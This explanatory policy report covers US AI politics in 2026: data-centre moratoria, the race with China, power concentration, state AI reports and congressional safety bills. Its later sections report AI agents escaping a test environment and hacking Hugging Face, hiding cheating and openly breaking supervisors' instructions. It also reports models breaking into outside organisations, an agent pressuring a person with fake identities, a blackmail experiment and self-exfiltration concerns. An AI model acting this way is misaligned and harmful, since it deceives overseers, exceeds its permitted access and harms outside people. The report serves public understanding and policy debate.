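The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity prices is mixed. Researchers at the Berkeley laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases. But in the PJM grid, which serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, the independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing power capacity for 2025–26 to data centres. That is about $140 per person, though businesses pay a good part of it. Mahoney's claim that data centres have contributed to soaring prices nationwide seems too broad for the years up to 2024, but it may be more accurate now because demand has grown and spare capacity has shrunk in some regions.

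### Water and land

The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons of water directly in 2023, mostly for cooling. Public water systems supply more than twice that amount in a day. Power stations that supply data centres use much more, but Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, still calls the water use "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". One large campus can strain a small town's supply, particularly during a drought. Clayton Tucker, who won the race for Texas agriculture commissioner after promising to fight data centres, said ranchers everywhere had told him they feared for their water.

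About 87% of existing data centres are in urban areas, but developers plan to build most new ones in rural areas, according to a Pew analysis. Mahoney says that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour, and traces much of the national opposition to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site.

### What voters and experts are afraid of

The Delphi panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even with safeguards. The panel and the voters who turned against data centres both saw a serious problem, but they focused on different harms. The panel's category covers the energy AI consumes and the materials and carbon footprint of its hardware, while the voters mostly talked about bills, water and farmland.

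It isn't obvious how AI's environmental effects could become catastrophic by 2030, and the answer may depend on whether experts counted damage that occurs later. The International Energy Agency's 0.5% figure for data centres equals about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each tonne does about $190 of damage, most of it in later decades. At that rate, data centres would cause about $34 billion of damage a year, or $171 billion over five years, which is above the panel's $100 billion threshold. AI accounts for only part of those emissions, although its share is growing. Experts could therefore give catastrophe a high probability if they counted future damage, but would give it a very low one if they counted only the damage done by 2030.

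A measure that satisfies voters may do nothing about what experts fear. If a company pays for its own gas-fired power station, it protects its neighbours' electricity bills but increases emissions and local air pollution. Moving a project from New Mexico to a wetter state would help ranchers without helping the climate. Evaporative cooling saves electricity but uses more water, so cutting emissions can also conflict with saving water. Requiring clean energy would address emissions more directly and has majority support in both parties, but it would do little for someone who doesn't want a data centre next to their farm.

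### The moratorium bill

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a proposed federal moratorium in March 2026. The U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop construction and upgrades at any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover any site of more than 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or very high-power server racks, whether or not it runs AI.

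Construction could restart only after Congress passed laws that met several conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and ensure that the public shared in AI companies' wealth. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising consumers' bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and allow affected communities to reject them. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws.

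At first the bill had little support. In March, Daly of the Associated Press thought it was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. On 1 July, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that a House committee preparing to vote on data centre legislation was not considering a moratorium. By the end of July, the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, was threatening a moratorium if his party won the House (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*).

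Democrats then won both chambers. On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for the bill to pass, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Trump could still veto it, and an override requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Using data centres to slow AI

Some supporters of a moratorium, including the sponsors of the moratorium bill, want to slow AI as a whole. Sanders's office says the bill is meant to slow AI development so that democracy can "catch up". At the launch Sanders called AI an existential threat to the human race, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. Most of the bill's 16 findings are warnings about jobs and catastrophic risk, or calls to regulate or pause AI. Only one is about a data centre's electricity use, and none mentions water.

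Other supporters emphasise different dangers. Sanders's summary says that unsafe AI products threaten "the future of humanity", but the corresponding passage in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) refers to "long-term economic and social stability". At the November press conference, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy costs, the grid, and air and water pollution.

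Data centres are an attractive target for people who want to slow AI because training advanced models takes enormous computing power, and a government can find a gigawatt data centre much more easily than it can find dangerous software. But under a construction ban, companies could keep training models in existing data centres, and better software would let them do more with the same chips. Until Congress passed the required laws, the moratorium would not stop a company from releasing an unsafe model.

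Developers could also build abroad. The export ban is meant to prevent this, but it would not stop a country that makes its own chips. The bill cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of a slowdown, but says both would support one only if other countries slowed down too.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objects that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The group has an obvious interest in opposing the bill, but the bill does cover some large sites that don't run AI. The moratorium could also last indefinitely, because the conditions for ending it include a guarantee that AI won't displace workers, which no government knows how to provide.

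The alliance between local opponents and people worried about AI itself may not last either. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds data centres. If companies pay for their own power, use less water and share more tax revenue, many local opponents will have got what they wanted. Crowley, now Wisconsin's governor-elect, is considering rules on disclosing water and energy use, local consent, and protection for ratepayers and taxpayers, none of which would limit what the AI models running in data centres can do.

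## The race with China and the concentration of power

According to the moratorium bill, Amodei and Hassabis would support a slowdown only if other countries slowed down too. A company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. The Delphi panel called this pressure competitive dynamics and put it among its five most severe risks, along with power centralization. Many American politicians also talk about an AI race, but they usually mean one with China that the United States has to win, while the panel worried about the racing itself.

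### How a race can raise risk

Saeri and colleagues describe the race as a collective-action problem. A developer that restricts a dangerous capability, or spends money protecting its model from theft, bears the cost alone and may lose customers to less careful rivals, while everyone benefits, including those rivals.

In an invented example, two labs compete for a market worth 100. If both are careful or both race, they split it evenly. If only one races, that lab takes 80. Each lab that races also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each lab 100. The table shows what each lab can expect to earn.

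| | Lab B is careful | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| **Lab A races** | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

When only A races, for instance, it takes 80 in sales and loses an expected 10 from accidents, which leaves 70. Whatever B does, A earns 20 more by racing, and B is in the same position. So both race, which raises the chance of an accident from zero to 20% and leaves each with 30 instead of the 50 they would have had if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies.

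The table leaves out losses to everyone outside the two labs. If the accident would also do 1,000 of damage to the rest of the world, each racing lab adds an expected 100 to other people's losses to gain 20 for itself. A regulator could change both labs' choices with a fine of 25 for racing, because racing would then leave a lab worse off than being careful, whatever the other lab did.

The dilemma also disappears if the accident is bad enough for the labs themselves. If it cost each of them 400, racing would gain a lab 30 in sales but add 40 to its expected losses, so both would choose to be careful. This makes it harder to explain why people who think AI could end humanity keep building it quickly. They may think their rivals are more dangerous. Anthropic has written, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at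 the frontier. A lab that believes this can see its own racing as a way to reduce the risk. If two labs each believe they are the safer one, both may race however bad they think the accident would be.

Countries face a similar choice, but with military and economic power at stake instead of sales. No government has authority over them to impose the fine, so they would need an agreement that let each side check whether the other was complying.

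### What members of Congress have said

For *What Washington Says About AGI*, an analysis from early 2026, the author tried to collect every member of Congress's public statements on AI. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for the statements. Another, GPT-4o, scored each member on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about existential risk, and how much competition with China drove their views. The author then compared these scores with a measure of each member's ideology.

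Claude found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. The published list of 21 has ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders. Seven of the 21, six of them Republicans, were worried only or mostly about losing to China. One of the six, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, said that if the US fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". The other 14 showed at least some concern about safety. Four of them were Republicans, including Josh Hawley of Missouri.

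Far more members mentioned China than AGI. On the analysis's scale, members scored 0 if they never mentioned China, 50 if they cited it among other reasons, and 100 if they cited it as the only reason and as a serious race. Most members with statements considered China in their thinking about AI. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive ones to cite China alone. Most of the members with the greatest concern about existential risk were Democrats.

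These results give a rough overall picture, but the individual scores deserve little weight. The author spot-checked some of them and found them reasonable but noisy. Each score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o gave each one. If the model gave a 60% chance to a score of 90 and a 40% chance to a score of 30, the member would get 66. Averaging makes a score depend less on chance, but 66 might not fit either reading of what the member had said. Claude may also have missed statements by some of the 151 members, and those who have said nothing in public may still have views.

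The analysis covers statements, not votes. A commenter who works in policy warned that a politician can express concern about a danger and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The author also didn't score members on the concentration of power, so the analysis doesn't show how many worry about it. It was published before the AI incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed what many members say.

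### A hearing about winning

Some members of Congress worry about both Chinese AI and the safety of AI in general. In mid-2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, arguing that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". He was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. That same week, he and the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI models out of the US government.

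Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an AI system that the whole world would have to contain. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, named China as the concern, then suggested something like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

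According to the AI blogger Mowshowitz in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, most of the hearing was still about winning the race with China. Tokuda asked two other questions before asking about superintelligence, and left no time for an answer. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century.

One witness, Mark Beall, offered a way to reconcile the two fears. He described one race between countries for economic and military advantage, and another in which humanity races against time to keep superintelligence under control. He wanted the US to compete hard in the first, but also suggested a narrow dialogue with China about shared risks and ways to verify what each side was doing.

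Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether safety and speed were in conflict. Jack Clark of Anthropic said they weren't, and compared AI to cars, which sell better because they have airbags. Another witness, Mahnken, replied that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. Clark's comparison works for failures that customers notice, such as unreliable answers, but less well for a danger that falls mainly on other people, since a buyer has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers.

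### Is falling behind China the greater danger?

Supporters of racing argue that very advanced AI could give one country a large, perhaps permanent, advantage over the others. If China's government developed it first, it could use that advantage to control its own people more tightly and to coerce other countries. They say an American slowdown would make this outcome more likely, because China would not slow down in response. They also argue that a country with a lead can give up some of it to work on safety without falling behind.

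People who are very worried about AI accept much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Beall's second race points to the main objection. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, it matters much less which country builds it, because that country would lose control of it. Mowshowitz adds a practical objection. Mahnken described China as a fast follower that copies American advances soon after they appear. If that's right, China can match a faster American pace, so speeding up doesn't necessarily widen the lead, and both countries reach dangerous systems sooner.

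The two sides could agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Suppose that racing carries a 20% chance of losing control of AI and a 10% chance that China takes the lead, while slowing down lowers the first to 10% and raises the second to 30%. Slowing down is then the better choice only if a Chinese lead would be less than half as bad as losing control. Someone who thinks it would be nearly as bad should therefore favor racing, unlike someone who thinks it would be a tenth as bad. These numbers are invented, and the real probabilities are at least as uncertain as how bad each outcome would be. If China also slowed down, for example, a slower pace might not raise the chance of a Chinese lead at all.

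There is a little evidence that China would talk about the dangers of AI. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it a dialogue on AI, but they otherwise described it in almost identical terms, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Chinese president Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian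 state news outlet.

Neither government has agreed to slow anything down. An incident channel would be valuable because it could stop a runaway AI agent from being mistaken for a deliberate attack, but both sides would still have the same reasons to race.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, by Bloomberg's count in The AI Daily Brief. The letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The tools might include ways to check how much computing power a company is using to train a model. Without them, nobody could tell whether a rival was keeping to an agreement.

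Some signers were blunter. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities.

In early September, the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter online calling on the companies not to wait for governments and to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. Such an agreement could violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, even for a good reason.

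Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that problem a few days later. He gave two reasons for slowing down, namely that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems. His plan had three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
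3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also answered an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He agreed that this applied to the pause proposed in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive and cheat, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them would greatly reduce the risk.

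*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump described it as "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In the two-lab example, a promise with no penalty changes the payoffs only if a lab that breaks it loses customers or staff.

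In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day, VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

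### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulations for its own benefit, often by making them too expensive for newcomers to follow. A $20 million audit would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $100 million in revenue 20%.

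Sacks had already told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He thinks the companies are free to slow down on their own, and that product liability, rather than government approval, should discipline them (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

Liability would be a partial remedy in the two-lab example. If a lab had to pay for all the damage its racing did to the rest of the world, it would expect to pay 100 and would stop. But a company can't pay more than it has. If the lab would go bankrupt after paying 150, its expected bill for adding 10 percentage points of risk is at most 15, which is less than the 20 it gains. Liability is therefore weakest against the very large disasters that Amodei is worried about, and it couldn't be enforced at all after human extinction.

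The suspicion of self-interest is still reasonable, and people who disagree with Sacks about regulation share it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf concludes that people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that by October lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the AI leaders as a political liability.

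Whether the plan would protect Anthropic depends on how a bill is written. A waiting period that covered only the company with the strongest model would give its rivals time to catch up, while one that covered every leading company equally would tend to preserve their current ranking. Exempting small developers would answer much of the objection about cost, but it would not stop a law from keeping the current leaders ahead.

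### How AI could concentrate power

The Delphi panel defined power centralization to include the concentration of wealth and control in governments as well as companies. Amodei proposes a state agency that could block any model. This would reduce companies' freedom to race, but it would also give the agency a good deal of power.

Saeri and colleagues report several mechanisms from the experts' comments that could concentrate power. The first is economies of scale in computing. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can afford it, and those that succeed earn the money to train the next one. Access to the best models can also reinforce itself, since a company can use an unreleased model for research that its rivals can't match. Finally, companies can use commercial success to gain political influence, which helps them win favourable rules and contracts.

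The researchers also cite a more radical argument. Ordinary people have some power because governments and employers have always needed them to work, think and consent. People can use that power by striking, shopping elsewhere or voting for someone else. If AI could replace most workers, soldiers and officials, rulers would depend on the public much less. A government that can run its army and tax office with AI has less to fear from a general strike. This is a forecast about far more capable and widely used systems, and it is not evidence of how soon power could shift.

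Amodei gave a related warning in a January 2026 essay, doubting that social and political systems were mature enough for the power AI would bring. Quartz summarised his concern as power growing faster than institutions do.

Measures against racing can conflict with measures against concentration. If the two labs in the example merged, the new company would have no rival to race against, but one set of owners would control the whole market. Splitting a dominant lab in two would divide that control but create a rival to race against. A legislature therefore can't assume that either more or less competition makes AI safer. Amodei's speed limit could help a little with both problems, because it would stop a leading company from immediately using each new model to extend its lead.

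### Competition law, public computing and taxes

Competition law is the most direct way to address concentrated markets, but it works slowly. The US government sued Google over its dominance in search in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and the judge didn't order remedies until September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive deals for its search engine and its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission also warned in a January 2025 report that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, could make it harder for other firms to get computing power and talent, but they did not bring a case.

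The EU's Digital Markets Act addresses this kind of problem by setting rules in advance for very large platforms. It covers search engines, app stores and cloud services, but has no separate category for AI models. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether the law's strictest rules should apply to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. A month later it opened an ordinary competition case over Meta's policy on rival AI chatbots in WhatsApp. These cases deal with who can reach customers or rent computers, so they wouldn't stop a company from gaining power simply by building a much better model.

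Governments can also provide computing power. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computers, data and models. In 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for several very large AI computing centres. The fund would help European universities and start-ups, but it is only about 3% of the more than $700 billion that five technology companies expected to spend on American data centres in 2026. Public computing on this scale can let outsiders study AI but can't give them anything close to the companies' power.

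Tax proposals mostly address the distribution of wealth. Sanders's staff have proposed a robot tax on large companies that replace workers, and the moratorium bill would require that the public share in AI companies' wealth. Anthropic has proposed capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The European Commission considered a levy on digital companies for the EU's next long-term budget but left it out of its July 2025 proposal.

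Such measures could spread the gains from AI much more fairly without changing who controls it. Someone with a stake in an AI company's profits would still have no say over which government or army could use its best model. If the more radical argument is right, people whose work nobody needed would also find it harder to stop a later government from taking the payments away.

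## Cyberattacks and loss of control: from omission to the centre of debate in 2026

Many people who want to slow AI down fear that it will make serious cyberattacks much easier, or that developers will lose control of their systems. American states barely considered either danger when they first studied AI. Both became central to the debate in Congress in 2026, after AI agents attacked real organisations during tests. By early December, none of the main bills to address these dangers had become law.

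### What 18 state reports left out

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulating AI* that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI, and that 18 had published reports. They compared the risks in those reports with those in 65 documents from the AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI dangers into 24 categories.

The researchers counted a risk only if a report explicitly described it as a risk, challenge or concern. A warning that someone's data might leak counted, but the statement "data privacy is important" did not. They gave a passing mention the same weight as a whole chapter. One researcher then matched each risk to one or more of the 24 categories, consulting colleagues when necessary.

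| Risk | State reports (of 18) | Research documents (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 11 (61%) | 63% |
| Lack of transparency | 9 (50%) | 33% |
| False or misleading information | 8 (44%) | 37% |
| Power centralization | 3 (17%) | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3 (17%) | 57% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 2 (11%) | 25% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1 (6%) | 19% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0 | 48% |

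Discrimination and false information came up about as often in the state reports as in the research. But no state report mentioned AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, while nearly half of the research documents did. The share of state reports that mentioned cyberattacks and weapons is 13% in the paper's text but 16% in its table. The text must be wrong, because two reports would be 11% and three would be 16.7%, which the table rounds down.

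With only 18 reports, one more mention would raise a figure by almost six percentage points. The gap for competitive dynamics could easily be due to chance, but the gap for AI pursuing its own goals almost certainly isn't. None of the 18 reports mentioned it, compared with 31 of the 65 research documents. If both groups had been equally likely to mention it, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

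The comparison is still a little unfair to the states. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that they chose research documents meant to classify AI risks, while the committees also had other jobs. Eleven of the 18 wanted to help their state's economy and ten wanted to improve government services. A committee deciding whether to use a chatbot for licence renewals has little reason to discuss biological weapons, and may well consider them a federal matter. The counts also don't measure how severe the committees thought each danger was.

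The reports may also miss concerns that legislators acted on separately. California's report came out in 2023. A year later, the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a "kill switch", but the governor vetoed it. Vermont's report dates from 2020 and most of the others from 2023 to 2025, so the study can't show these states' current concerns.

The committees paid more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks. In each of nine areas, the researchers gave each report up to two points for how fully it discussed the benefits and up to two for the risks. The 18 reports scored 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits in government services and 21 for risks. They mentioned no risks in agriculture. Industry may have influenced this emphasis. In New Jersey, for example, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from companies.

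### Claude Mythos Preview and the May letters

Many members of Congress became worried about AI-aided hacking in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws still had no fix, and Anthropic gave only selected customers access to the model. It also demonstrated the model to the House Homeland Security Committee in private, according to CyberScoop.

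*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026), a news article on a congressman's website, describes a roundtable on 16 April where members of a House subcommittee discussed AI. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about AI-made pornography, and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised energy use. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, the think tank that criticised Sanders's jobs estimate, did not think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

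On 13 May, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats in the House wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They asked for a plan to handle the surge in newly discovered software flaws, and for a voluntary framework to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models. They also wanted the government to monitor sudden jumps in AI capabilities in hacking, research relevant to weapons of mass destruction, and AI research itself. The letter (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026) is mostly about people stealing or misusing AI, and doesn't mention the possibility of a model acting against its developers' wishes.

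Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, did raise that possibility in a letter to Trump administration officials the same day. He wrote that there were "unresolved questions" about whether people could keep powerful AI under control (Office of Senator Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). He asked which incidents companies should have to report, such as a model trying to copy itself out of their computers, and what the government could do if a company stopped honouring a voluntary agreement. But Banks wanted the United States to be the first to build AI that outperforms people at AI research, a development that Amodei later proposed to slow.

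The White House was considering its own action on AI and cybersecurity, but internal disagreements had delayed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports that more than 60 Trump allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, wanted the government to review the most powerful models before companies could release them.

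### AI agents attack outside organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. More than a thousand agents took part, looking for answers to a task OpenAI had set them, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. They tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

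Two more disclosures followed within weeks. On 30 July, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, with the earliest case in April. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests. One agent had used fake online identities to pressure someone.

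These incidents differ in how strongly they suggest that AI systems will defy people. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment the company had tried to seal. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the environment connected to the internet, while the models were told in their instructions that they had no access. Anthropic concluded that the models had treated their targets as part of a simulation, and it blamed the way people had set up and run the tests rather than misalignment.

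Twenty-two House Democrats questioned that conclusion in a letter to Amodei published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). Anthropic's published evidence appeared to be the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked, but the company's own research had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. The members asked whether Anthropic had checked its explanation in other ways, such as by examining the models' internal activity or rerunning the tests under different conditions.

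The answer affects what governments and companies should do. If a model attacks a company only because it believes the company is part of an exercise, better test design might prevent a repeat. If it would attack a company it knew to be real, better test design would only contain the problem, and the model might do the same in ordinary use.

People can lose control of an AI system even if it isn't misaligned, because nobody can correct or stop a system without knowing what it is doing. According to Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), Anthropic took months to detect the break-ins.

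In that letter, sent to House Speaker Mike Johnson on 10 August, 19 Democrats demanded immediate hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" for a much larger catastrophe, and also warned about job losses. Republicans were investigating too. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman about plans for a Senate subcommittee inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and asked him to answer 16 questions by 1 October, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

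### A resignation and a proposed ban

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said he left partly because people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to a Reuters story that Ya Libnan republished as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

People who knew about bipartisan negotiations in the Senate told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a new AI safety bill, LaCasse reports. It can't have been the only motive, because the bill built on legislation that two of its three negotiators had already got through a committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The resignation probably made an existing project more urgent.

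Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further, announcing a bill that would pause advanced AI development, permanently ban superintelligence and direct the government to seek the same ban worldwide. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose banning superintelligence outright. In his announcement, Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face and argued that companies that admit they are losing control of a technology shouldn't be allowed to make it more powerful.

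Sanders described superintelligence as an artificial mind that is smarter than any human and can operate independently, beyond human control. A law based on that description would be hard to apply. A company could argue that its model was smarter than any human but still under control, and so fell outside the ban. A regulator might be able to disprove this only after humans had lost control of the model. A limit on something measurable, such as the computing power used for training, would be easier to enforce but might also stop harmless systems. Sanders and Casar announced the bill without releasing its text, which may address this problem.

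Other critics call such warnings hype that distracts from AI's effects on ordinary people. The 2026 incidents make it harder to dismiss every fear about loss of control as hype, because the attack on Hugging Face harmed a real company, however likely extinction may be.

### The competing bills in Congress

By mid-September, members of Congress had several other proposals to choose from.

| Sponsors | What the proposal would do |
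|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), House | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, including whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D), Senate | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control |
| Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R), House | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
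| John Thune (R), Ted Cruz (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D), Senate | Create a duty of care for developers, let the government block unsafe models and override some state laws |

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But the talks between Senate Majority Leader Thune, Senate Commerce Committee chair Cruz and Klobuchar seemed the most likely to produce a law in 2026.

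Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described the terms under discussion. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

A later Reuters report added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable", and the definition matters. For example, a company might test a model for a month without checking whether it could escape from the test environment. Regulators might find those precautions reasonable if they compared the company with others that also skipped the check, but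 almost certainly wouldn't if they considered what an expert would have advised after July 2026.

A power to block releases would also have done little to prevent the incidents that alarmed Congress, because they happened during tests. The duty of care might have helped, but only if it covered how companies test and use models internally as well as what they sell.

The bill might not have dealt with loss of control. Cruz wrote that he wanted to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, wanted tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Those are all dangers from people misusing AI. The negotiators had not published a text, and "catastrophic risks" could include models acting on their own, but neither statement mentions loss of control, which was also missing from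 all 18 state reports.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said the two parties still hadn't agreed on the bill.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes one dispute over who should run the safety tests. Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. The negotiators also planned to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, but she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had already warned of difficulties ahead because the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go.

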